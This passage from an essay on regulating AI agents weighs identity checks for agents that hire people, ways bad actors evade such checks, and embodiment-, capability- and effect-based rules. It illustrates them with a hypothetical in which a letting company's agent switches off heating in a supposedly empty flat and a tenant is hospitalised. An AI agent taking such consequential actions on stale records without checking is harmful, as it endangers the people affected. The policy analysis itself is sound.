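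IDs create a similar risk. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records could help criminals choose wealthy targets or find out which services an agent uses. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. These are good reasons not to demand a verified name for every search or blog comment, but weaker reasons not to check who is paying strangers to visit a named person's home. Mehta and Deshkumar found five listings that required workers to pass an identity check on a cryptocurrency or other financial website, although the requesters could use only a nickname.

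Lawful users would face refusals, approval requests and identity checks, though most of them would never have caused any harm. A large company can hire people to handle these requirements, but a volunteer who writes free agent software can't. Making the checks depend on the action would be fairer. An agent could compare prices without them, but would need a verified owner to send someone to a private address.

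People with bad intentions will try to evade these measures. They can run an open-weight model at home, borrow an ID and pay with a stolen card. This is a strong objection to relying on developers alone, because nobody supervises an agent that runs on its owner's computer. Chan and colleagues suggest that people and agents who deal with such an agent could report what it does. A marketplace can also screen its listings without knowing which model wrote them. Evasion is therefore a better reason for marketplaces, sellers and machine operators to run checks than for having no checks.

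### Three ways to regulate the same agent

Suppose a letting company uses an agent to look after 200 flats. The agent answers tenants' emails, books plumbers and adjusts the heating through a web page. One night in January, it turns off the heating in a flat that the company's records list as empty. An elderly man has moved in two days early, and by morning he is in hospital.

A rule based on embodiment would cover only AI with a robot body, such as the robot vacuum cleaner in the company's lobby. The rule would be easy to apply, and robots do need their own safety standards, but it would not have protected the tenant, because the agent that put him in hospital acted only online.

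A rule based on capability would depend on which model the agent used. Under a threshold like the one in SB 53, the agent would be exempt if it ran on a small model, even though a small model is enough to turn off a radiator. The developer of a much larger model would have to meet the rule even if the company only used it to translate letters. Capability matters more for hacking or weapons research, where a developer needs to know what a model can do before anyone decides how to use it.

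A rule based on possible effects would restrict each of the agent's tools according to how it could hurt someone. The agent could answer emails with few restrictions, but it might have to contact the tenant or get an employee's approval before turning off the heating in winter. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses comes closest to this approach, but it classifies systems by their provider's intended use and may not cover a heating control in an ordinary flat.

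The difficulty is predicting the effects. This is easy for an agent that can only change a temperature setting on a web page, but almost impossible for one with an open browser and a company credit card. An agent with that much access also needs its capabilities tested, because its list of tools no longer shows what it could do. In the heating case, a thermostat that no online command could set below 16°C would have been a much simpler precaution and would probably have kept the man out of hospital.
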